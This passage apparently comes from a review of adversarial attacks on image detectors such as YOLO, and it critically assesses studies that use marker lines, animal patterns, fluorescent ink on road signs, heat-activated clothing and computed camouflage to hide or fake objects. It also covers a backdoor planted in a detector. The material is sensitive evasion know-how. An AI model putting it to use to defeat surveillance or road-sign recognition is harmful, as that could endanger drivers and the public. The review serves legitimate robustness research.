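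People can't copy lines exactly, so the team also computed lines that still work when drawn with small errors. At each step, this version of the search tests four imperfect copies of the drawing, with the line ends moved at random and a quarter of the ink missing. The ends can move by up to 2.5% of the image size in each direction, or 5 millimetres on a print 20 centimetres wide. Lines that work only in one exact position score badly, so the search moves away from them.

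Four people then copied both kinds of line onto printed photographs with a black marker, and the team scanned the results. Printing and scanning alone changed the classifier's label for about a third of the unmarked photographs. The team excluded those photographs, as well as drawings whose digital version had failed, so the results below are not overall success rates. Khachaturov and colleagues published only percentages, so the counts are the smallest whole numbers that fit them.

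| Lines copied by hand | Label changed | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 to 7 lines | 62.5% | 10 of 16 |
| Ordinary, 8 to 12 lines | 34.8% | 8 of 23 |
| Error-tolerant, 3 to 7 lines | 100% | 8 of 8 |
| Error-tolerant, 8 to 12 lines | 68.4% | 13 of 19 |

Overall, the error-tolerant lines worked in 77.8% of drawings and the ordinary ones in 46.2%. Adding more lines weakened the attack on paper, although it had strengthened the digital version. The team suggests this is because people find it hard to copy many lines accurately.

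The perfect score may overstate how reliable the attack is. Even if the eight trials were independent, an attack that works 69% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them. The trials weren't independent, because the four people all drew on the same 20 photographs.

The drawn lines also gave the attacker little control over the resulting label. Only 25.9% of the error-tolerant drawings produced the same wrong label as their digital versions. Attempts to force a particular label worked poorly on screen and on paper.

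The study's most serious gap is that it doesn't report a test of randomly placed lines. If printing and scanning can change a third of the labels, any scribble might change the labels of some of the remaining photographs. Having people draw the same number of random lines on the same prints would have shown how much the computed positions added.

The team also tested a real paper cup, which the classifier initially labelled "beer glass" with a confidence of 0.87. Four people stuck black tape around the cup but not on it, because the search had kept the lines off the cup itself, and the label changed every time. The trial covered only one cup in one setting. It shows the influence of the surroundings and not of recolouring, because the cup's own surface never changed.

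The team used only black lines in these tests because black shows up on any background, and left coloured lines as a possible extension. Black ink lowers all three colour channels, so most of its effect would probably survive in a greyscale image. After the taping, the classifier's guesses included "nail", "paintbrush", "screwdriver" and "rule" (a ruler). These are all long, thin objects, which suggests it was responding to the shape of the lines. A test of colour would need the same lines in an ink as bright as the surface beneath, so that only the hue changed.

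Marks can also affect detection by covering an important part of the object. *Attacks on YOLOv3 Object Detection Model for Detecting Stop Signs*, an undated student project, tested YOLOv3 and the smaller YOLOv3-Tiny on images of stop signs partly covered by black, red and white rectangles. YOLOv3 found the sign in every head-on view, even with the letters covered, but YOLOv3-Tiny did not. Both models missed some signs seen at an angle, even though the word was still legible.

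The project gives no results for the same angled signs without rectangles, so the angle alone may have caused those misses. The evidence is weak because the project used only a handful of images and reported no mAP. It does suggest that YOLOv3 can recognise a stop sign without its lettering, which matters when interpreting tests where paint covers the word.

### Animal patterns

*Study of AI Object Detection* (Hopson, Boonthum-Denecke and Mkpong-Ruffin, Hampton University, spring 2026) comes closer to recolouring because no algorithm chose the patterns. The team used Photoshop to put cheetah and giraffe patterns on pictures of a cow, a horse, a dog and an elephant, covering the whole animal, half of it, or the body without the head and legs. They ran the 24 edited images through YOLOv8 and YOLO11.

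YOLOv8 gave the wrong top label to 3 of the 24 images and YOLO11 to 5. All of these errors involved the horse:

| Pattern on the horse | YOLOv8 | YOLO11 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Horse 0.90 | Horse 0.94 |
| Cheetah, whole animal | Dog 0.55 | Dog 0.55 |
| Cheetah, half | Horse 0.82, cow 0.33 | Dog 0.89, horse 0.78 |
| Cheetah, body only | Horse 0.63 | Dog 0.76 |
| Giraffe, whole animal | Giraffe 0.89 | Giraffe 0.89 |
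| Giraffe, half | Horse 0.87 | Horse 0.87 |
| Giraffe, body only | Giraffe 0.89 | Dog 0.42, giraffe 0.29 |

The other animals kept their correct top label in every image, though sometimes with much less confidence. A full cheetah pattern lowered the dog's score from 0.83 to 0.50 in YOLOv8 and from 0.93 to 0.34 in YOLO11. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, both models still detect that dog, but at 0.5, YOLO11 misses it. The elephant's score never fell by more than 0.02 in YOLOv8 or 0.07 in YOLO11.

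Hopson and colleagues conclude that simple patterns can make both models misclassify objects or fail to detect them. Their results support the claim about misclassification for one horse, but not the claim about failed detection, because the tables list at least one detection for every edited image. Counting one of the four animals as vulnerable gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 81% for the share of all animals that are vulnerable, and the four weren't chosen at random.

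Some of the YOLO11 figures may also be wrong. Five of the 12 results for the patterned horse and dog are the same for both models to two decimal places, which is unlikely for two separately trained networks. For the horse with the full giraffe pattern, the text gives YOLO11's confidence as 0.58, while the table gives 0.89, the same as YOLOv8's. A copying error would explain both problems.

The team chose the patterns after an earlier test on 100 animal photographs, in which YOLOv8 mislabelled every leopard. If the team used the standard weights, which are trained on COCO, no correct label was available, because COCO has no class for leopards or cheetahs. The mistakes would then not be evidence that spots cause detection errors.

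The giraffe result is still interesting because a pattern that nobody had optimised produced a confident wrong label. Hopson and colleagues suggest that a horse and a giraffe have similar bodies apart from the neck. The arrangement of the patches probably contributed more to the error than their colours, since brown and cream are ordinary colours for a horse. The team could check this by making the same horse plain brown, or by keeping the giraffe pattern and changing its hue.

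The study has no physical test, and the team lists printed or worn patterns as future work. Digital edits can misrepresent a physical effect. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested YOLO with a computed patch in view and changed the hue either with real coloured light or with an equivalent edit to the image. mAP was 0.40 under the real light and 0.14 with the edit, so the edit made the attack look much stronger than it was.

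### Ordinary paint and food dye

No published study, student project or conference paper appears to have measured YOLO's mAP on the same real objects before and after applying ordinary paint or food dye. Any figure for the mAP loss from food colouring would therefore require a new experiment.

The closest before-and-after figure is for a sticker. *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) describes a YOLO detector trained on Chinese road signs and tested on 1,000 images. Its mAP fell from 0.82 to 0.23 when software added a sticker to the signs. The algorithm tried about 435 positions per image on average to find one that worked, so someone who put the sticker on a sign without such a search would probably do less damage. The team also photographed real signs with stickers, but the mAP figures come from the edited images.

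In *CNCA*, a study of simulated cars, a random camouflage lowered YOLOv3's AP50 by 0.07, which gives a rough comparison for paint. The camouflage added edges as well as new colours, so a single even coat might well lower it less, though a coat that matches the background could lower it more.

Food dye differs from marker and paint in ways that would affect a test. It is transparent, so its effect depends on the colour of the food. It soaks into absorbent foods such as bread or icing and can colour them fairly evenly, without adding sharp edges as marker lines do or changing the object's shape. The marker results depend on edges, so they are a poor guide to the effect of an even dye.

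The earlier transparent-layer model gives an idea of the colours to expect. The examples below use the same blue dye as before, and a yellow dye that passes 95% of red, 90% of green and 30% of blue light in one crossing. The food reflectances are illustrative.

| Food and dye | Reflectance before | Reflectance after | Luminance before | Luminance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, blue dye | (0.80, 0.40, 0.05) | (0.13, 0.14, 0.04) | 0.46 | 0.13 |
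| White icing, blue dye | (0.90, 0.90, 0.90) | (0.14, 0.32, 0.73) | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| White icing, yellow dye | (0.90, 0.90, 0.90) | (0.81, 0.73, 0.08) | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The blue dye turns the orange a dark olive and removes about 70% of its luminance. If a detector then missed the orange, the cause could equally be the darkness or the new hue. The yellow dye on white icing would be a better test of hue, because it gives a strong colour and removes only 22% of the luminance. But cakes come in many colours, so a detector may not need a cake to be white. An orange is better for testing whether a detector depends on an object's typical colour, but it is harder to dye because water-based dye beads on its waxy skin.

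A tester could avoid this problem by dyeing peeled or cut fruit, but would then need an undyed control because peeling or cutting changes the fruit's shape and texture. Water alone can darken some foods and make them shinier, so the control should get the same amount of water without dye. Fresh food also browns and dries out, so the undyed pieces have to be left for as long as the dyed ones.

If recolouring reduces detection most for objects with a typical colour, dye should affect the detection of an orange more than that of a cake. But some dyes may have little effect even on the detection of a food with a typical colour. For example, the blue dye would turn a yellow banana dark green, and unripe bananas are also green. This reasoning doesn't show how much detection would worsen, and the loss could be close to zero for a detector that relies mainly on shape.

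### Fluorescent ink on road signs

Fluorescent ink absorbs invisible ultraviolet light and gives off visible light. In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) put this ink on road signs, where it was nearly transparent until an ultraviolet lamp made it glow. They chose the size, position and colour of the glowing marks with a search that used only a model's outputs.

The team filmed the signs with the camera of a Tesla Model Y on a closed road. It then ran the video through YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on a computer, so the test didn't involve the car's own sign recognition. In one attack, the glow was meant to hide a real sign. In another, a glowing outline was meant to make the detector report a stop sign on a blank panel. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack succeeded:

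| Surrounding light (lux) | Sign hidden, YOLOv3 | Sign hidden, Faster R-CNN | False sign, YOLOv3 | False sign, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 91.6% | 87.8% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| 500 | 83.6% | 80.1% | 98.7% | 93.4% |
| 1,000 | 69.2% | 64.9% | 95.2% | 88.3% |
| 2,000 | 53.8% | 48.4% | 94.1% | 86.1% |
| 3,000 | 31.5% | 25.9% | 89.6% | 83.4% |

Brighter surroundings weakened the attack because the glow made up a smaller share of the light from the sign. Relative to the surrounding light, the glow was a fifteenth as strong at 3,000 lux as at 200 lux, if the lamp's output stayed the same. The steady fall in the hiding rate is good evidence that the glow caused the failures.

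Yuan and colleagues took measurements only up to 3,000 lux, and full daylight is usually above 10,000 lux, so their claim that the false-sign attack works even in clear daylight goes beyond their measurements. The hiding attack's success rate had fallen by two thirds by 3,000 lux, so it would probably fail most of the time on a bright day.

The attack also worked less often when the car was moving. The false sign fooled YOLOv3 in 98% of frames when the car was standing still and in 83% at 15 kilometres an hour. For Faster R-CNN, the rate fell from 91% to 77%. The team didn't test the higher speeds at which most drivers would meet a road sign.

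The tests of distance and angle used classifiers that were given images of the sign alone, taken from up to 20 metres away. A simple network stayed above 91% at every distance, while Inception v3, an older Google classifier, fell to between 70% and 77% at the farthest points. Changing the angle had little effect except at the extremes, 60° to one side and 30° to the other. A detector must also find the sign in the scene, so these limits may not apply to YOLO.

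Each row of the table is based on between 3,655 and 4,374 frames. At 30 frames a second, that is two to two and a half minutes of video, so there are far fewer independent trials than frames.

In a control test with the lamp off, the models recognised the inked signs normally, so the unlit ink wasn't the cause. But the lamp brightens the rest of the sign as well as the ink. The study doesn't report shining the lamp on a sign without ink, or on one with glowing marks in random places, so it is unknown how much of the effect comes from the chosen arrangement.

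In the first of the study's several digital comparisons involving colour, the team rendered red, green and blue fluorescent materials on a stop sign. Red lowered YOLOv3's confidence the most, which the team attributes to the model's greater sensitivity to long wavelengths. This is doubtful, because the network receives three values per pixel, not wavelengths. The materials also responded differently to the lamp, so one may have glowed more brightly than another.

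In the second, the team tried 27 colours of mark on two sign classifiers. Black was the least effective against both. A light violet-blue was the most effective against one and yellow against the other. These two colours have luminances of about 0.27 and 0.93, so brightness alone is unlikely to explain the ranking. Hue probably matters, but a tester can't assume that the same colour will be the most effective against every network.

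Area and position also had large effects. Bigger circles of ink worked better than smaller ones, as did marks near the centre of the sign compared with marks at its edge. Filled circles worked much better than straight or curved lines, which succeeded less than 60% of the time against Inception v3. The team attributes this to circles covering more of the sign. The weaker result for lines fits the marker study's finding that a single line seldom changes a label, although the two studies used different images and models.

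Covering the sign may account for part of the effect. The simulation blends the ink with the surface:

new pixel = (1 − α) × old pixel + α × ink colour

Here α is the opacity of the glowing ink, which the team set between 0.7 and 0.9 in its main digital tests. At 0.8, the difference between a white letter and the red around it shrinks to a fifth, whatever the ink's colour. The glow therefore hides markings as well as changing their colour. A test with glowing ink in the sign's own red would help to separate the two effects.

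In a later study, *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used fluorescent ink in a backdoor attack, which tampers with the detector itself. They trained the detector on pictures in which the trigger, a glowing red heart on a sign, came with a wrong label or none. The tampered YOLO11 worked almost normally on ordinary signs, with an mAP between 99.1% and 99.8% depending on the dataset and the attack. In 104 photographs of signs with the glowing heart, it failed as intended 96% to 98% of the time.

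The team took those photographs from 5 metres away at 1,000 lux. Success fell significantly beyond 20 metres, because the heart became too small in the image. Moving the heart to the centre of the sign raised success by an average of only 0.91 percentage points across the models.

The detector had learned to fail when the heart appeared, so these rates are not evidence that YOLO11 is sensitive to red ink. Another distinctive mark might have worked as well. To measure the effect of the ink itself, the team would have to run an untampered YOLO11 on the same photographs. The experiment matters to anyone testing a model downloaded from an unknown source, because such a model could pass every ordinary colour test and still fail on one particular mark.

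### Clothing with heat-sensitive dye

*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, November 2025) describes a T-shirt with a computed pattern hidden under thermochromic dye, which is black when cool and transparent when warm. Heating pads in the fabric make the pattern visible. The pads also form warm shapes meant to fool infrared cameras, but those results concern heat rather than colour.

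The dye loses its colour between 28 and 32 °C. The pattern starts to appear after about 30 seconds of heating and is complete within 50. To turn black again, the dye has to cool to about 3 °C below the temperature at which it cleared. Because the change depends only on temperature, a hot day could reveal the pattern without the pads.

The team first tested its patterns digitally, by pasting them onto people in photographs. The success rate was the fall in the number of detections, divided by the number without the pattern. On the INRIA collection of pedestrian photographs, the results were:

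| Detector | New pattern | Older computed pattern (AdvYOLO) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 54.4% | 34.6% |
| YOLOv5 | 49.9% | 31.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.8% | 29.7% |
| DETR | 38.4% | 25.2% |

DETR is a detector with a different design, based on transformers, the networks also used in language models. In the best case for the attacker, YOLOv3 still produced almost half of its original detections. This measure counts detections without matching them to people, so a new false box would cancel out a person the detector missed.

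For the physical tests, the team printed the ten most successful patterns on T-shirts and filmed people in rooms, a lift, a shopping centre and a street. The team reports an overall success rate above 80%, but the published results are mainly example images and don't include the number of people or frames for each setting. A physical rate above the digital one would be unusual, though using only the ten best patterns could explain part of the difference.

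In one example, the visible-light detector's confidence in detecting the wearer fell from 0.85 before heating to below 0.4 afterwards. Long and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, so this counts as a miss. At the common threshold of 0.25, it might still count as a detection, and the attack's success rate could be noticeably lower.

The shirt worked at up to 30 metres and at viewing angles within 35°, again judging from example images. Farther away, the visible-light detector found the wearer because the pattern was too small and blurred in the image. The limit would change with another lens or resolution, since a camera that captures the wearer in more pixels also records more of the pattern.

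The cool shirt is a good control because the person, the fit and the heating pads stay the same when it is heated. It was plain black and did not hide the wearer. But heating introduces brighter colours, new edges and a computed pattern all at once, so the test can't show which of these affected detection. The bystanders in ordinary clothing show only that the detector was working.

The digital comparison gives some evidence that the design of the patch matters, and that a bright patch on the chest isn't enough to explain the result. The older and new patterns were both computed and had the same area, but their success against YOLOv3 differed by about 20 percentage points. The new patch also has an irregular outline, so the difference can't be attributed to the arrangement of colours alone. A shirt that revealed the same colours in a random arrangement, inside the same outline, would show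 how much of the remaining effect comes from colour and ordinary edges.

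## Colour patterns chosen by computer, in simulation and on real objects

In simulation, a computed pattern can hide an object almost completely. The paint scheme that *TACO* (Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli, 2024) computed for a simulated truck lowered YOLOv8's AP50 from 0.73 to 0.01. A computed pattern had much less effect on a real car in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* (Di, Cai and colleagues, 2026), where YOLOv8's AP50 fell only from 0.987 to 0.959. However, that pattern had been optimised against a different car and an older detector, which could also explain the smaller drop.

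### Averaging over views and lighting

A pattern on a real object has to work from many directions and in changing light. The search therefore lowers the detector's average score over a range of simulated conditions. In simplified form, it solves

P* = arg min over P of [ average over t of s(P, t) + λ × N(P) ]

P is the pattern's colours and their positions. Each t is one combination of camera angle, distance and lighting, and s(P, t) is the detector's score for the object under those conditions. N(P) is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, and λ sets its weight. The search for error-tolerant marker lines also took an average, but over imperfect copies of a drawing.

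The pattern with the lowest average score isn't always the one that hides the object most often. Suppose pattern A gives a score of 0.05 from the front and 0.85 from the side, while pattern B gives 0.30 from both. The search selects B, because its average is 0.30 and A's is 0.45. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, however, the detector finds the object in both views of B but misses it in one view of A.

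Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, computed patterns for clothing, varying the viewing direction, the lighting and the person's size in the image during the search. In a digital test, the pattern hid people from Faster R-CNN 93% of the time, compared with 59% when the search did not vary the person's size.

The usual printability penalty compares each pixel p with a list of printable colours c and adds up the distances to the nearest one:

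N(P) = Σ over p of (min over c of ‖p − c‖)

A pixel of pure screen blue, (0, 0, 1), adds 0.46 to the penalty if the nearest printable colour is (0.10, 0.20, 0.60). The search therefore tends towards duller colours. The penalty's accuracy depends on the colour list, which someone has to measure from real prints under a particular light.

Many searches also penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, because a printer or camera would blur them. Dimitriu and colleagues found that weights around 0.1 worked well for this penalty. At a weight of 100, the search produced an almost plain black truck and the pattern lost much of its effect, which suggests that black paint alone would not have hidden the truck.

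### Searching with gradients or with queries

A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change in each pixel would affect the score. The search uses the gradient to adjust all the pixels a little at each step.

For a painted object, the calculation also has to match each pixel in the image to a point on the object's surface. Dimitriu and colleagues made pictures of their truck in Unreal Engine 5, a program for making realistic video games. They then trained a network to imitate the program's images, because a network provides the gradients that the search needs. For every scene, they also gave the network a picture of the truck in plain grey to show where light and shadow fell.

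Their search adds −log(1 − b) to the loss for each class score b in the boxes that lie mostly on the truck. A score of 0.9 adds 2.30 and a score of 0.1 adds only 0.11, so the most confident detections have the greatest influence. The sum covers all 80 COCO classes, which discourages patterns that only change the detector's label from "truck" to another class such as "bus".

An attacker without the detector's weights has to submit an image, called a query, to test each pattern, so adjusting thousands of separate pixels would take far too long. *ColorFD*, published in August 2026, instead places four flat-coloured squares on each aircraft in an aerial photograph. Each square needs two numbers for its position and three for its colour, so the search has to choose only 20 numbers per aircraft.

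The search method, differential evolution, starts with a set of random arrangements. It makes new ones by taking the differences between some arrangements and adding them to another, and keeps a new arrangement if it lowers the detector's total score. To narrow the search, the team first moved solid squares of several colours across each aircraft and recorded where they lowered the score most. These places were mainly on the wings and the front and middle of the fuselage.

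The team tested the squares on 407 aircraft in 100 photographs. YOLOv3u and YOLOv5u are Ultralytics versions of the older models with a newer head. The table gives the share of aircraft that each detector missed:

| Squares on the aircraft | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Random noise | 7.1% | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| Random noise in sensitive places | 6.4% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
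| Computed, anywhere on the aircraft | 71.5% | 70.8% | 95.1% |
| Computed, in sensitive places | 78.9% | 79.6% | 88.2% |

In the last row, AP50 for YOLOv5u was 0.145, compared with 0.982 for untouched aircraft. BADEI, a rival method that used the detector's weights, hid 77.6% of the aircraft from YOLOv5u, so ColorFD lost little by working without the weights in this test. But ColorFD computed its squares separately for each photograph, without averaging over views, and some photographs needed several attempts.

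The noise controls show that covering a small part of an aircraft does little to hinder detection, even in a sensitive place, but not how much the choice of colour matters, because fine noise blends towards grey when the detector shrinks the image. Flat squares in random colours at the computed positions would be a closer control.

For the physical test, the team stuck squares of coloured paper, chosen from 75 colours, onto four metal model aircraft. YOLOv5u missed all four. The camera stayed in one place, and the team warns that a large change in viewpoint, scale or camera position would weaken the effect. The results are example pictures without success rates, and only four models were tested. Even if these were independent trials, a method that works only 47% of the time would succeed on all four in about 5% of such tests.

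An attacker can also combine the two approaches by training a copy of the detector on its answers and then using the copy's gradients. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, compared this with other digital attacks on a YOLOv5 model that recognises 21 kinds of snack:

| Patch on the product | Products hidden |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 34% |
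| Computed for Faster R-CNN | 50% |
| Computed for a copy of the detector | 65–72% |
| Computed with the detector's own weights | 91% |

The copy was a larger model from the same YOLOv5 family, which probably helped the attack. An attacker who didn't know the type of detector might do worse.

### Keeping the layout and changing the colours

Most studies optimise a pattern's colours and layout together. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, the June 2026 study of computer-rendered clothing, fixed the palette and optimised only the layout.

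A Voronoi pattern gives each pixel the colour of the nearest point in a set of coloured points. In the study, neighbouring colours blend slightly near their borders, so that moving a point changes the image gradually and the search can follow a gradient. Each pattern had 256 points, so the search adjusted 512 coordinates, whereas adjusting every pixel of the 256 by 256 image freely would involve 196,608 colour values.

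The study computed its patterns against YOLOv10b, a mid-sized version of YOLOv10, and used five camouflage palettes. It then cut out the rendered people and placed them on new backgrounds. The scores are AP50–95:

| Palette | Random layout, original background | Computed layout, original background | Random layout, new background | Computed layout, new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Spring | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
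| Coastal | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Sahara | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Urban 1 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Night 1 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The study reports that the computed layout lowered average precision by 0.32 to 0.43 on the original backgrounds and by 0.35 to 0.51 on the new ones. Subtracting the rounded scores in the table gives slightly different values. All scores were higher on the new backgrounds, perhaps because cutting out the people left a visible edge around them.

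The random layouts also show roughly how much the palette alone affects the score. Scores for different palettes differed by up to 0.11 on the original backgrounds, about a third of the smallest loss from a computed layout, but by only 0.03 on the new backgrounds. The palettes may therefore have differed mainly in how well they matched the original scenes, although three random patterns per palette are too few to be sure.

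A computed layout lost its effect with every other palette the study tried. A printed pattern might fail in the same way if its colours differed enough from the intended ones.

Smaller colour errors weakened the pattern less. In the study, changing one colour at a time in a single Forest Spring pattern raised the detector's average precision by at most about 0.17. Turning one green into cyan made the pattern more effective, while turning it towards purple weakened it.

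The largest loss came from brightening an almost black green to lime. Making the same dark green purer had hardly any effect, but it changed the pixel values by no more than 8 out of 255. Brightness therefore seems to matter, and even the shift from green to purple makes the colour much darker. A full palette swap also rearranges the light and dark areas, so it doesn't prove that the pattern depends on hue. Swapping in palettes with matching luminance would test whether it does.

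The patterns also lowered the scores of other detectors. Across models from YOLOv9 to YOLO12, the drop averaged about 0.37 and ranged from 0.18 for YOLOv9e to 0.51 for YOLOv10s. Some small models' scores fell less than those of large models, partly because they were already about 0.20 lower with random patterns.

The share of each person that a pattern covered made a large difference. Rectangular patches computed in the study and pasted onto people in COCO photographs gave an average precision of 0.39 to 0.42, compared with 0.45 for random patches. The clothing patterns covered more of each person than these patches did. All of these tests were digital, and the study leaves printing and colour calibration to later work.

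### Matching a patch to a product's colours

Packaged snacks are useful for testing colour because every packet of a brand looks much the same. Na and colleagues computed patches to make YOLOv5 mistake one snack for another. The patches ended up with colours similar to the target product's, whether the search started from grey, random colours or the target's average colour. The detector had probably learned to use those colours, though the patches also took on similar shapes.

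Starting from the product's colour made the search faster but no more successful. The search settled after about 86 rounds, compared with 127 when it started from random colours and 140 from grey. The average success rate was 24.3% from the product's colour, 25.8% from random colours and 25.5% from grey.

The team then tested whether patches that matched the product more closely worked better, but the evidence that they did is weak. The team compared 63 patches using five measures of similarity in each of two colour systems. The highest correlation with success was 0.284, for the chi-square measure in the HSV system. Tested alone, a correlation of that size would have a p-value of about 0.024, but it was the highest of ten, and the 63 patches covered only 21 products. When the team kept only patches with a success rate of at least 10%, the chi-square correlation rose to 0.401, but the other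 four HSV correlations were negative.

Na and colleagues nevertheless added the chi-square measure to the search, as a penalty for colours unlike the product's. With the penalty at its best weight, the success rate for making the detector mistake one snack for another rose from 16.5% to 18.0%. In a separate attack that made the detector report fruit that wasn't there, the success rate rose from 44.0% to 48.0%. Repeating the search from different starting points could plausibly produce differences of this size.

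The team also printed patches and placed them on a shelf under a webcam:

| Purpose of the patch | Snacks, frames fooled | Fruit, frames fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a product | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Create a false product | 24.0% | 44.6% |
| Change the label | 10.1% | 10.2% |

Printed noise patches made the detector fail in only 4 of 150 frames for one snack and 2 of 150 for one fruit, so covering part of the product doesn't explain the high hiding rates. The hiding patches didn't use colour matching. The other two kinds of patch did, but the team didn't print versions without it, so the shelf test can't show whether it helps.

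### A simulated truck and a real car

Dimitriu and colleagues compared their computed truck pattern with the truck's original single colour, an ordinary military camouflage and random pixels. They counted "car" and "truck" as the same class. The scores are AP50:

| Truck's surface | YOLOv8 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original colour | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.613 | 0.838 |
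| Ordinary camouflage | 0.806 | 0.731 | 0.652 | 0.777 |
| Random pixels | 0.671 | 0.721 | 0.554 | 0.820 |
| Computed pattern | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.138 | 0.316 |

The algorithm changed only the truck's bodywork and canvas cover, not its wheels or bumpers. Ordinary camouflage made the truck easier for all three YOLO models to detect. Random pixels lowered YOLOv8's AP50 by only 0.06, so the algorithm's choice of pattern accounts for nearly all of the loss in AP50.

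The figure of 0.010 may be too low for new scenes. Dimitriu and colleagues describe 17 truck positions for the search and 8 others for the test, with 1,000 images of each position. But they also write that the search ran on the "8000 unseen samples", which are the test images. Unless this is an error, the search and the test used the same scenes.

Di and colleagues covered a Peugeot 307 with matt plastic film carrying a pattern from their group's earlier work. They took 394 photographs of the car outdoors, before and after covering it, from all sides, at two distances and from a rooftop. The confidence threshold was 0.25.

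| Detector | AP50, plain car | AP50, patterned car | Missed, plain car | Missed, patterned car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 98.8% | 94.1% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 98.7% | 95.9% | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| YOLO11 | 99.0% | 97.2% | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| SSD | 99.5% | 98.5% | 14.1% | 12.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.4% | 92.0% | 13.6% | 10.4% |
| RT-DETR | 99.5% | 98.4% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

With the pattern, YOLOv5 missed the car about four times as often, yet its AP50 fell by less than 5 points. Average precision can therefore understate the harm at a fixed threshold.

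The result for YOLO11 is less certain. Di and colleagues took the two sets of photographs about a week apart, and they cite this delay as one reason why SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the patterned car less often than the plain one. If different conditions could lower Faster R-CNN's miss rate by 3 points, they could also have raised YOLO11's by 3 points. The test used only one car and had no control with a random pattern.

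Di and colleagues also compared simulation, a scale model and the real car, which gives a better measure of the gap than comparing their car with the simulated truck:

| Setting | YOLOv5 misses, plain → patterned | YOLOv8 misses, plain → patterned | YOLOv8 AP50–95, plain → patterned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 28.8% → 59.5% | 29.2% → 63.2% | 57.6% → 22.9% |
| Scale model | 31.6% → 19.8% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 60.2% → 35.0% |
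| Real car | 3.9% → 17.0% | 4.7% → 10.5% | 87.9% → 88.4% |

In simulation, the pattern raised YOLOv8's misses by 34 percentage points. On the real car, it raised them by 6 points, and AP50–95 went up slightly. YOLOv5 missed the scale model less often with the pattern, but its precision fell from 97% to 45%, so the pattern caused false or badly placed detections instead of misses.

The plain car was also much easier to detect in reality than in simulation. In one example, the pattern lowered a detector's confidence from 0.90 to 0.74, and the detector still clearly found the car. Had the confidence started at 0.40, the same drop would have made the detector miss it. Some of the gap between simulation and reality may therefore come from differences in how hard the images were, rather than from damage to the pattern.

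### A printed patch under coloured lamps

Schack and colleagues studied the gap between digital and physical tests in a room with controlled lighting. They placed a printed patch with a computer-generated pattern near household objects, including a bottle, a cup and a tennis racket. They then compared photographs taken under a coloured lamp with digitally recoloured photographs of the same scene.

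To make the comparison fair, they trained a small network to find the changes in hue, brightness, contrast and purity that best reproduced the lamp's effect. The patch still worked much better in the edited version, where YOLOv3's mAP was 0.14, than under the real lamp, where it was 0.4. Both figures come from a single pair of scenes, and the network had only 23 training images, so the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

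YOLOv3 itself performed steadily under every lamp colour, but the patch had little effect when the lamp's hue was between about 200° and 300°, from blue to magenta. Rotating the image's hues digitally weakened the patch only slightly, and at different hues, between 150° and 200°.

One possible reason is that a coloured lamp can erase part of a pattern that a hue edit would only recolour. Take a patch with an orange area of (0.80, 0.40, 0.05) next to a green one of (0.10, 0.60, 0.10). A blue lamp of strength (0.1, 0.1, 1.0) turns them into (0.08, 0.04, 0.05) and (0.01, 0.06, 0.10). Both are almost black, and the largest difference between them in any channel falls from 0.70 to 0.07. Rotating the hues by 120° instead gives (0.05, 0.80, 0.40) and (0.10, 0.10, 0.60), which still differ by up to 0.70. Schack and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that COCO has few red or violet images.

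The team also attached a second type of patch to the objects and tested it with YOLOv5. This patch became less effective under similar lamp colours. It hid the bottle completely under most lamps with hues between 43° (orange) and 197° (greenish blue). Under lamps with hues between 223° and 312°, YOLOv5 detected the bottle with a confidence of 0.42 to 0.53, compared with 0.67 in normal light without a patch.

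Brightness had mixed effects. With fixed exposure, strong light overexposed the image and cancelled the first patch's effect. The patch on the picture of a person worked better in brighter light, with the detector's confidence falling from 0.63 at 4 lux to 0.01 at 61 lux. The patch on the tennis racket was less effective in brighter light.

### Why patterns weaken outside the computer

Di and colleagues give several causes for their weak result, but their experiment can't show how much each one contributed:

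- **A different car.** The team had to stretch, cut and join the pattern to fit the Peugeot.
- **Enlargement.** They enlarged a pattern made for a 1:24 model to full size, using a network that fills in missing detail. This blurred and distorted parts of it.
- **Uncovered parts.** The wheels, windows and headlights stayed visible and still looked like those of a car.
- **Light and materials.** Sunlight, the film's surface and the limited range of printable colours changed the pattern's appearance. In the room experiment, a photograph of the printed patch also had duller colours and softer edges than the original.

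A pattern can still work after it is printed and photographed. *R-PGA* (2026) compared patterns on a 1:24 model car, using about 1,200 photographs of each. YOLOv3's AP50 was 0.91 for the original car and 0.28 for the car with the most effective pattern. The camera was 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres for a full-size car.

Lighting affected some patterns far more than others. The best pattern gave an AP50 of 0.18 in normal light, 0.30 in strong light and 0.36 in low light. For an older pattern, GCAC, the figures were 0.23, 0.64 and 0.82. Testing only in normal light would have made the two look almost equally effective.

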